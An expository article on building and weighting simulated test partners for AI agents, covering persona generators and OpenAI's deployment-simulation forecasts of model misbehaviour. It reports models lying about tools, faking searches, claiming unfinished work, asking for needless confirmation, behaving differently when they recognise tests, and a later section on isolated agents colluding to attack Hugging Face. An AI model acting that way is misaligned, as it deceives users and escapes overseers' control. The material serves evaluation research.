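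Their generator is a program that takes a short description of a setting, such as clients of food delivery apps in London, and two or three axes along which people might differ, such as budget. It has an LLM place one persona after another on the axes, and then expand each position into a fuller description. The researchers improved the program rather than the personas themselves so that it would work in settings they hadn't thought of.

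To grade a version of the program, the researchers had it write 25 personas for each of a batch of settings. An LLM then answered a questionnaire as each persona, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The average answers on each axis give the persona's position in a space of two or three dimensions. Coverage is the share of that space within a fixed distance of at least one persona. The researchers estimated it with 10,000 random points, and set the distance so that an evenly spread population of the same size would cover 99% of the space. They also used five other measures of spread to prevent shortcuts, such as placing a few extreme personas in the corners and none in between.

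AlphaEvolve then ran for 500 rounds. It is a Google DeepMind system that has an LLM edit a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Some of the editing instructions asked for personas with internal contradictions, and others just asked for a crazy idea. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to the model that wrote and played the personas. On ten settings that the search had not used, the best program covered 82% of the space, while personas from Nemotron, Nvidia's collection of 100,000 descriptions based on US demographic statistics, covered 73%.

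These results don't show that people like these personas exist. To test that, Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire on five personality traits. In a nearest-neighbour check, a persona counts as within human bounds if it is about as close to some real person as real people are to one another. The reverse check measures what share of the human distribution the personas span. The last column of the table gives the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

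| Source of the personas | Within human bounds | Human distribution covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator that Claude Opus 4.6 revised for diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron personas | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Standard generator from the Concordia simulation library | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| A first name and nothing else | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

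The evolved generator had the best coverage and the closest match to the human distribution, even though nobody had optimised it to match people. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that maximising coverage "is not at odds with density matching". They argue that LLMs playing a person tend to be agreeable and alike, so correcting this is necessary for a realistic population.

### Does coverage cost realism?

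The result is real, but it depends on where the generators started. The population in the bottom row covers little more than a quarter of the human range, and all its members are within human bounds. Spreading out such a population will bring it closer to people at first. Suppose that people's scores on a trait and a generator's scores both follow bell curves with the same centre, and that the standard deviation for people is 1. If the generator's standard deviation is 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.81. At 1 it is zero, at 2 it is 0.32, and at 4 it is 0.92. Widening the generator from 0.5 to 2 would cut the divergence by more than half, but leave the population twice as varied as people. So we can't tell from a falling KL divergence whether the evolved generator is less varied than people or more varied.

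The five-point scale also limits how far a persona can fall outside the human range. Even the most extreme persona can only answer "strongly agree", as many real people do. A persona can therefore leave human bounds through an unusual combination of traits, but hardly through the strength of any single trait. The evolved generator scored 98.0% because two of its 100 personas fell outside, which is too few to say whether the true rate is nearer 1% or 7%. The other methods had none outside, which is compatible with true rates of up to about 3%. Only a large loss of realism would show up in these results.

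The coverage figure matters more for someone building a partner pool, because resampling can't add a kind of person the pool lacks. Paglieri and colleagues say that a population covering the full range can be resampled to match any target distribution. That is right in principle, but their best population left 37% of the human distribution uncovered.

Personality answers may not predict how a persona behaves. The evolved descriptions often state the persona's position outright. One persona, a former electrician, declares that his "AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91". If an LLM reads that line and then rates the threat from AGI (artificial general intelligence) as high, this shows mainly that it can follow the description. The simulation also cleared the persona's memory after each question, so its answers did not have to be consistent, whereas a negotiating partner has to deal with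 the consequences of its earlier messages.

Paglieri and colleagues also looked at open-ended behaviour by having personas tell jokes and argue after a car crash. Personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. The evolved ones included a motorist who threatens legal action and another who tells him he probably spends his weekends alphabetising his stamps. This is better evidence than the questionnaire that the personas' variety carries over into conversation, but the researchers call their measures of text diversity noisy, and they had no recordings of real drivers for comparison.

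Personality questionnaires often don't cover the test partner's habits that affect an AI agent's score. A Big Five score doesn't obviously predict whether a customer will volunteer information too early, as Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers often did. An evaluator who wants plausible customers should measure how much simulated customers differ from real ones in what they do in the conversation, such as how much they disclose and how soon they give up.

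### Who counts as a real example

Distances also depend on which people the researchers kept in the reference data. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to write life stories from the posts of real users of Bluesky, a social network. It excluded users with fewer than 100 posts in two years, because the LLM would have had to invent too much, and users with more than 1,000, because their posts wouldn't fit into the model's input. Both limits are sensible, but the upper one is only about 1.4 posts a day, so it removed the network's most frequent posters. An evaluator who used the remaining users as the reference would find no close neighbour for a customer who writes constantly, and would mark that customer as implausible.

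Rahimzadeh and colleagues then checked whether LLMs playing these personas answered opinion surveys as Americans do. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distances on the two surveys were 0.35 and 0.38, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for human respondents, so personas written from real people's posts were still about five times as far from the survey respondents as the human benchmark was. Basing a partner on a real person therefore doesn't make an LLM behave like that person when it plays the part.

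### Asking a judge

The easiest method is to ask a judge whether the partner seems realistic. Paglieri and colleagues gave 1,000 of their evolved personas to three LLM judges. Gemini 3 Flash found 0.8% of them implausible, Claude 4.5 Haiku 2.3% and GPT-5.4 Mini 7.0%. These rates are low, which suggests that the search didn't fill the population with implausible personas. But the highest rate is almost nine times the lowest, so removing every persona a judge rejects would delete 8 personas or 70, depending on the judge.

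The rejected personas were mostly mild oddities, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund professional. Such a student surely exists somewhere. The judge rejected the persona because the two traits rarely go together. That is a reason to give it a small weight, but a yes-or-no filter gives it no weight at all.

Judges can also err in the opposite direction. Each detail added to a description reduces the number of people who fit it, but often makes the person seem more real. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the more detailed description to be more probable. A generator that expands a one-line sketch into a detailed biography is therefore likely to raise the description's realism score while lowering the probability that anyone matches it.

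Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used a judge on a much larger scale in *PersonaFactory*. They generated over 740,000 descriptions of people who talk to chatbots, including typing habits such as capitalization, spelling mistakes, emoji and switching between languages. An LLM that had not written any of the descriptions scored each for internal coherence, for whether the job suited the place, and for general realism. About 95% passed. When the researchers used the descriptions to rewrite real and synthetic chat messages, human experts found the resulting conversations plausible.

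Scoring each persona's plausibility doesn't measure whether the collection as a whole has realistic proportions. At first the generator kept making Swiss people watchmakers or software engineers, so Doan and colleagues drew occupations independently of region to avoid stereotypes. The proportions in the collection therefore reflect their sampling rule rather than any country's workforce. An evaluator who drew partners at random from it would get unrealistic frequencies, even though each persona can be believable by itself.

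Doan and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Pagan and colleagues that a trained classifier can still tell LLM-written text from human text. So a judge may accept as human a message that a classifier would identify as LLM-written. Such a classifier is a stricter test than a judge's opinion, but it detects how a partner writes, so a seller with stilted sentences and a common bargaining strategy would fail it.

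### Partners built from human limits

Simmons and colleagues gave simulated players the physical limits of people and let them learn to play within those limits, rather than generating partners and scoring their plausibility later. They used a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

The limits come from research on reaction times and perception:

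- A player sees the game with a delay that averages 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its keypress takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the controls.
- After acting, it can't start a new action for about 120 to 150 milliseconds, and it must hold each key for at least 80.
- It doesn't notice changes in speed or tilt below a threshold, which grows with the size of the quantity, as it does for people.

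The delays vary from moment to moment, and each simulated player has its own average delays and eyesight. Otherwise, they all pursue the ordinary goal of the game. Simmons and colleagues chose not to reward some players for caution and others for risk, which would have built the designers' idea of human variety into the pool.

In a pilot, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues, all new to the game, each played ten rounds alone. The researchers compared their play with that of 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained simulated players on 22 features, using the *energy distance*. This is the typical gap between members of two groups, adjusted for the variation within each group, and it is zero only when the groups are distributed identically. Constrained players were 4.12 from the people and unconstrained ones 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart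 on average. The constraints removed nearly half the distance, but the constrained players were still about three and a half times as far from the people as the two halves were from each other.

Most of the gain came in how the players handled the keys. People pressed the side thrusters about 0.9 times a second, constrained players 1.6 times and unconstrained players 6.1 times, which is faster than any person could sustain. But the constraints made the players less like people on five of the 22 features. People and unconstrained players left both controls alone about 45% of the time, while constrained players did so only 31% of the time. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, and constrained players took 131, slightly less than unconstrained players. The constrained players were also too alike, and the time they held the main engine varied less than a third as much as it did among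 people.

This approach shows that a person could physically play as the partner does, but not that many people would, because the researchers drew each player's delays evenly from a range instead of matching how common each delay is among people. It also doesn't test intentions, so a saboteur with human reflexes would pass. Human reflexes are the wrong limit when the partner in deployment is another AI agent.

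Simmons and colleagues have planned but not yet run a study in which 100 people will play alone and with four kinds of trained agent. Until then, nobody knows whether agents that practised with constrained partners cooperate better with people, or whether a ranking of agents based on simulated partners still holds when people replace those partners. The pilot covers only solo play, so it provides no evidence about how people fly when someone else controls the main engine. A person would also adapt to a teammate over several rounds, which the constrained partners can't do.

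Every agent in the study did worst with the constrained partners. Scores also varied far more across constrained partners, with a standard deviation above 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 in the three conventional pools. If people vary that much as teammates, the conventional pools make agents look more dependable than they are, but if people are easier to work with, the constrained pool makes agents look worse than they are.

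### What 40 people revealed about a generated pool

The 2025 paper *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* did test its agents with people. The researchers generated Overcooked partners with XPM-WM, a version of the method described earlier that trains partners in a learned model of the game. They trained one agent with those partners and two others with partners from the older methods CoMeDi and LIPO. Forty students then each played 20 games, with the kitchen and the agent varying at random.

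The researchers did not compare the generated partners with people move by move, but the scores allow an indirect comparison. With new partners from XPM-WM, the agent trained on that kind of partner delivered 6.6 dishes per game, the LIPO agent 4.9 and the CoMeDi agent 3.8. With people, all three scored about the same. Averaged over partners from all three methods, the agents' scores were also much closer (5.8, 5.7 and 5.1). Mixing partners from several generators therefore predicted the results with people better here than using XPM-WM partners alone, though a near tie is an easy result to predict.

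The researchers also tested whether the agents coped with different human habits. They grouped the students by how often they fetched plates, how often they picked up onions and how much they moved, then measured how far each group's score departed from the average. The total departure across the six groups was smallest for the XPM-WM agent, but for onions its departures were the largest of the three. The measure also mixes habit with skill, because a student who fetches many plates may just be a good player. The study therefore gives some reason to think that the generated partners covered common human habits, but little evidence of how often each one resembles a real person.

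### A prior from evolution

All of these methods need human data or human judges. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) proposed a distribution over partners that needs neither. This "Darwin-Wallace distribution", described in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), starts from a *universal distribution*, which gives every possible program a weight that roughly halves with each additional bit of length. One such distribution supplies the agents and another supplies the environments, which any number of agents can enter. The distributions then change from generation to generation, so that the agents worth testing against are the ones that survive among other agents.

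A simple example shows how such a rule affects a strange partner. In the coffee-bean market of Huang and colleagues, a buyer has $30 and values a bean at $8. An ordinary buyer who pays $6 per bean gets five beans and gains $10. A buyer who cites the imaginary coffee treaty gets ten beans at $2 each and gains $60 if the seller believes it, and we assume gains nothing otherwise. If one seller in five believes it, the treaty buyer gains $12 on average, more than the ordinary buyer, and spreads. If one in 200 does, the average gain is 30 cents and the treaty buyer dies out.

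That conclusion assumes that each buyer makes one attempt in the same amount of time. Software can approach 200 sellers while an ordinary buyer deals with one, and in that time even the weaker tactic earns $60 while the ordinary buyer earns $10. The partner's plausibility therefore depends on how much a buyer loses when an attempt fails, which the partner's description doesn't include.

Nobody can calculate the full distribution, because its universal starting point is uncomputable and no existing market has gone through its generations. The 2012 paper suggests approximating it with the tests themselves. Researchers would assess agents, then put those agents into the environments for the next round, much like a tournament in which earlier entrants become the opponents. This method would also drop any partner that does badly for itself, even though confused customers do so every day and keep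 coming back.

### Strange partners and rare ones

Scores based on past data rate a new kind of partner as implausible, however likely it is to appear in future, because it has low likelihood under that data and no near neighbours in it. The problem is worst where the population of partners is changing quickly. For example, a purchasing agent will soon deal with other companies' AI agents, built on models newer than the reference data, and a score fitted to human buyers would rank all of them as the least plausible partners. Paglieri and colleagues similarly say that matching past distributions is unsuited to forecasting how people will respond to new technology.

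Judges don't need past data in the same way, but they react to strangeness, which doesn't always match rarity. A lower-case message that mixes two languages and skips the punctuation looks odd beside the tidy prose that LLMs produce for simulated users, yet Doan and colleagues built their collection because real people write like that all the time. The fraudster who mails an empty package sends messages that look exactly like everyone else's, so a judge reading the conversation would have no reason to rate that seller as implausible, however few such sellers there are.

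The methods can rate the same partner very differently, as the treaty buyer shows. A model of past negotiations would give its story almost no probability, and no recorded buyer would closely resemble it. A judge would probably call it absurd. But anyone with a keyboard could carry it out, so human limits don't exclude it, and the evolutionary argument favours it once attempts take little effort. Its true share of deployment could stay at zero for years, then jump within a week if one person finds that the story works and posts it online.

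## Estimating which partners an agent will meet

A plausibility score ranks partners, but a forecast requires a number for the deployment share p(b). A company that already runs an agent can estimate this share from its logs of past interactions by labeling each one with the type of partner and dividing the count for each type by the total. In the invented market with five types of seller, 980 cases of fabricated authority among 200,000 logged purchases would give an estimated share of 0.49%.

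The precision of an estimated share depends mostly on how many cases turn up. With k cases, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, which is 3% for 980 cases and 22% for the 20 absurd sellers expected in the same log. If a type never turns up in n interactions, its share could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or one purchase in 67,000 in this log.

Labelling adds another error, which is worst for rare types. Suppose the company has an LLM sort the logs, and it mistakes 1% of ordinary sellers for absurd ones. It will flag about 2,000 ordinary purchases along with the 20 real cases, so the estimated share will be about a hundred times too high. Someone has to reread the flagged cases, or at least a sample of them.

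Even a careful reader of the conversations will miss some partners. The company can spot sellers who mail empty packages only by linking each conversation to what arrived. The records also omit people who refuse to let the company keep their data and people who haven't shown up yet, including those who would be interested only in the new agent.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested how well logs predict a new model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method, called *deployment simulation*. The test partners are users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the agent under test is a model that OpenAI has yet to release. The researchers draw conversations at random from real traffic, without sorting users into types. Every kind of user therefore appears about as often in the test as in the logs,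 and nobody has to estimate p(b) for each type.

The method has four steps:

1. **Sample openings.** From recent traffic with the old model, the researchers draw user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate the reply.** The new model writes the next reply, in a setup that imitates the real product.
3. **Grade it.** An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. An LLM grader with fixed instructions then checks for each known kind, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
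4. **Check the forecast after release.** The researchers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the two rates.

The rate at which model X misbehaves on openings from model Y's traffic is r(X→Y), and its misbehavior rate once people use it is r(X). The forecast is that r(X) will equal r(X→Y).

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million conversations with four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the behaviours were kinds of harmful reply, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and from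 software that connects to the models directly. The forecasts therefore describe people who chat with ChatGPT under these conditions, not the companies that build their own agents on the same models or the parties those agents deal with.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI already had another way to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common, using "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are in effect a pool of difficult partners, chosen without regard to how often each kind occurs.

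Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The methods disagreed in five cases, and simulation was right each time. Three of those cases concerned extremist content, and two concerned help with violent crime. In the extremist content cases, the challenging prompts produced no unsafe reply from any model, so they gave no direction. The simulated rates there were only about one reply in 100,000, so simulation's three correct answers rest on a handful of replies.

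The 92% also covers only large changes, which the researchers could not identify until after release. Across all 27 comparisons, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Across the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A simple baseline for judging that error is to assume that each new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The table compares the two forecasts for six of the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4. The first three columns of numbers give flagged replies per 100,000.

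| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast off by a factor of | Unchanged rate off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
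| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Over all 20 behaviours, simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by the log loss

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of flagged replies among N replies sampled after release. The loss is larger the more improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were right. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, and a test of whether simulation was better gave p = 0.66. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the lazy forecast hard to beat. Simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the other 9.

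So simulation is most useful when behavior is about to change, as when lying about tools tripled. But an evaluator can't tell in advance whether a forecast of a large change is right. For made-up facts, simulation predicted that the rate would halve, and it rose instead.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, they concluded that the audit would have caught it beforehand. They knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, so the evidence is limited to one fairly common example.

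The team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The revised forecasts came after the release, but they were still blind because nobody on the team had looked at the results yet. Simulation predicted rates more closely than the challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in the challenging-prompt baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they don't call the result confirmatory.

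### How rare is too rare

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations. To work out what it could have missed, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit detects any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. On these assumptions, the audit should detect any new behaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000. A behaviour at that threshold would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, so fewer than ten occurrences would be very unlikely. OpenAI's summary of the research puts the limit for simulation at one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one such case on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none.

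An audit of 700,000 purchases by the invented purchasing agent would probably catch the absurd sellers, since the agent fails with one of them in 0.005% of purchases, or about 35 times. It would probably miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations would miss about nine times in ten. They suggest oversampling the openings most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling, which is what importance weights do.

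### Changed users or an unfaithful test

A forecast from logs can go wrong because users now send different messages, or because the test setup differs from the real product. The two causes need different remedies, and Williams and colleagues separated them by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own traffic, once they had some. The ratio between the forecast and the real rate then splits into two factors:

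r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket measures the effect of changed openings, because only the openings differ. The second measures the effect of an unfaithful setup, because its openings come from the same traffic as the real rate. The two effects can cancel. If the old openings make a behaviour half as common in the simulation as the new ones would, and a flaw in the setup makes it twice as common, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

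The largest errors came mostly from the setup. A perfectly faithful setup would have cut the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from the product's, which they have since fixed.

The previous model's users were a fairly good stand-in for the next model's, which is encouraging for anyone who estimates partners from logs. But the GPT-5.4 traffic came only from the second and third weeks after its release, when people had had little chance to change their habits.

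Traffic also seems to vary even when the model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between one release and the next, though some of this weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions rather than from users. For the behaviours that varied most, the changes between releases were larger than the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled openings from long periods to get broad coverage, and concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have been a better choice.

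### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Besides their frequencies, real openings have a second advantage: they give the model little reason to think it is being tested. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests. These evaluations included tests for scheming and cheating, coding tasks and a mathematics competition. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

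The copy relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A model can easily recognise an exam question as a test without solving it any differently. Recognition is more worrying in tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of the scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how its overseers would judge it in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the cheating tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A second LLM read this reasoning and judged that it often influenced what GPT-5.2 did.

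For a partner pool, this means that f(b) can be wrong as well as p(b). Suppose an agent behaves carefully whenever its partner seems artificial. The most exotic partners are the most likely to seem artificial, so the agent's measured failure rate with them will be too low. Correcting the weights afterwards can't fix this, because the error is in the results. The danger may be growing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

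### A partner who cannot react

A deployment simulation gives the new model the opening of a conversation between a person and an old model. The person's messages respond to the old model, and nobody answers the new model's single reply. The opening is therefore a good record of what people say but a weak model of a partner who adapts.

The difference can be made exact. Treat a partner of type b as a rule that gives the probability b(m | h) of each message m after a conversation h so far, and an agent X as a rule X(a | h) for each reply a. The probability that b and X produce a particular conversation is the product

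b(m₁) × X(a₁ | m₁) × b(m₂ | m₁, a₁) × X(a₂ | m₁, a₁, m₂) × …

The logs come from the old agent Y, so they contain conversations in the proportions that b and Y produce together. If X would have replied differently at a₁, the partner's next message m₂ would probably have been different too, and the log doesn't contain that different message.

If a seller falsely claims authority and the old purchasing agent refuses, the seller may give up and quote the normal price. Replaying the conversation from its last message then tests a new agent only on an ordinary offer. A more gullible agent would have agreed at the start and then received a larger request. The log therefore understates the risk most where the new agent is weaker than the old one. The same problem arises with an attacker who tries a second story when the first fails. In the coffee-bean market, a seller loses money only when it closes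 a deal, which can take until the fifth turn, so grading one reply to a fixed opening would miss many of the losses.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single reply can't capture how users and the model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That result is plausible for the behaviours they tracked, since one reply is enough to insult someone or lie about a tool, but it is weak evidence about negotiations.

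For coding agents, the researchers used an LLM to simulate the tools' responses. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, programs and network services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. This LLM could read the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and network services that it could not alter. The test used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees.

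A second LLM tested the simulation's realism by trying to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5% when it had all of it, where 50% would mean guessing. Both the simulator and the judge were versions of GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots that a person or a different model would notice. Still, the result shows that replayed logs can support a reactive environment if the simulator has enough information about the original one. However, unlike a compiler, which responds to the same command the same way each time, a fraudster tries to find out what works.

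OpenAI has continued to use the method for coding agents. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A public substitute for private logs

Outside evaluators can't read ChatGPT's logs, and AI companies seldom share such data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time if they agreed to have their conversations published. The conversations are old, and about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. In 3% of the sample, the user only said hello.

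Forecasts that used about 100,000 of these conversations as openings were less accurate than those from OpenAI's recent traffic, but they had some predictive value. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

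Sheahan and Carroll tied six categories to agentic use, meaning tasks in which the model acts through tools over many steps. These include lying about tools, calculator hacking and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors were about 37 times larger in these six than in the other categories, but that number is hard to interpret. They also give an average factor of 3.6 over all eight categories of misalignment, which include these six. A factor can't be smaller than 1, so on that measure the six could exceed the rest by five or six times at most. The 37 must come from another measure, which they don't define. It is still believable that the errors were larger in the agentic categories, since few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools.

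Agents that negotiate or place orders are closer to those six categories than to ordinary chat. WildChat therefore covers the partners that are easiest to study but contains little information about the ones an agent's developer most needs to know about.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared models from different companies by collecting 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and having GPT-5.4 Thinking flag anything it considered misaligned, without a fixed list of faults. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings of these models were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973 (1 means the same order) and 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

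It is surprising that ordinary conversations, including some that consist of a greeting, rank models almost exactly as invented emergencies do. Sheahan and Carroll see two possible explanations:

- WildChat may pick up a general safety tendency that carries over to high-stakes situations. A model that is careful with small things would also be careful with large ones.
- Petri's overall score may owe much to common faults, such as making things up, following instructions badly or agreeing too readily. Both methods would then measure general quality, and the agreement would tell us little about rare, severe failures.

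They say they don't know which explanation is right. The answer affects how useful an exotic pool is. If the first explanation holds, an evaluator could rank agents with cheap, realistic partners and expect the ranking to hold in rare situations. If the second holds, the average over an exotic pool may hide the failures that the pool was meant to reveal. Ranking the models again by Petri's most severe failures alone could help settle this. If that ranking still matches WildChat's, the first explanation becomes more likely.

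Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, and any two measures that change steadily from older to newer models will rank those models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's own models. Replacing it with o3, another OpenAI model, hardly changed the order, but the two judges could share a bias. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how often any of these models will fail in use.

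### Partners missing from past logs

All of these forecasts assume that future partners will resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues list ordinary reasons why they might not, including new applications, world events, new tools, changes to privacy rules and the seasons. They also warn that their results come from successive models in one series, so they are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. People will bring such a model tasks they never brought to the old one, and the old logs contain no conversations that open with those tasks.

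The agent's own behaviour can also change who turns up. The deployment share then depends on the agent, so write p_X(b) for the share of partner b once agent X is in use. A forecast that combines the old agent's logs with the new agent's failure rates misses the true rate by

Σ [p_X(b) − p_Y(b)] f_X(b).

This error is small if partners come and go for reasons unrelated to the agent's weaknesses. It is large if those weaknesses attract partners, since the shares then rise where f_X(b) is high. In the invented market, sellers who fabricate authority cost the company $980 per 1,000 purchases at their usual share of 0.49%. If word of the weakness spreads and their share rises to 5%, the cost is $10,000, though nothing about the agent has changed. An agent that never gives in would drive fraudsters away, so its logs would make the market look safer than it would be for a weaker successor.

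Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect for AI agents. The closest evidence is the finding that changed openings caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-5.4. That finding covers a few weeks of chat use, and most of the users had nothing to gain by exploiting the model.

Records of agents dealing with other agents are even more limited. The largest public source in 2026 is probably Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) collected 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments by 175,886 agents between January and April, which they believe is the first large archive of its kind. But the agents rarely have back-and-forth exchanges. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that only 5% of comments reply to another comment, and *MoltNet* (2026) found that only 2.9% of the pairs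 of agents in contact comment on each other's posts. Moltbook therefore contains few of the longer exchanges an evaluator would need to learn, for example, how a seller's agent reacts to a refused offer.

The language models, instructions, memory and tools behind Moltbook accounts are also generally unknown, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers the platform up to the end of July. Without this information, an evaluator can replay an agent's words but can't rebuild the agent and let it respond. Williams and colleagues' main study doesn't supply it, because it excluded the direct connections that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models.

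Even complete logs would have omitted partners that an agent was never meant to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of about 1,200 agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. The agents began to communicate and formed an unplanned group, which attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

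These agents were one another's partners, but a forecast from earlier runs would have put the share of such partners at zero, because OpenAI had designed the test so that each agent worked alone. Each partner was ordinary, another OpenAI agent on the same kind of task, but as a group they influenced one another in ways that testing one agent at a time could not show. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one agent reasoned that it should obey the collective and, after some delay, seems to have been persuaded to try something that would make it fail its own task.

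The investigators also ran into the labelling problem on a large scale. They had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part. They found it unreliable for this work and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them. A company that uses its own models to sort its logs into partner types has to trust them in the same way.

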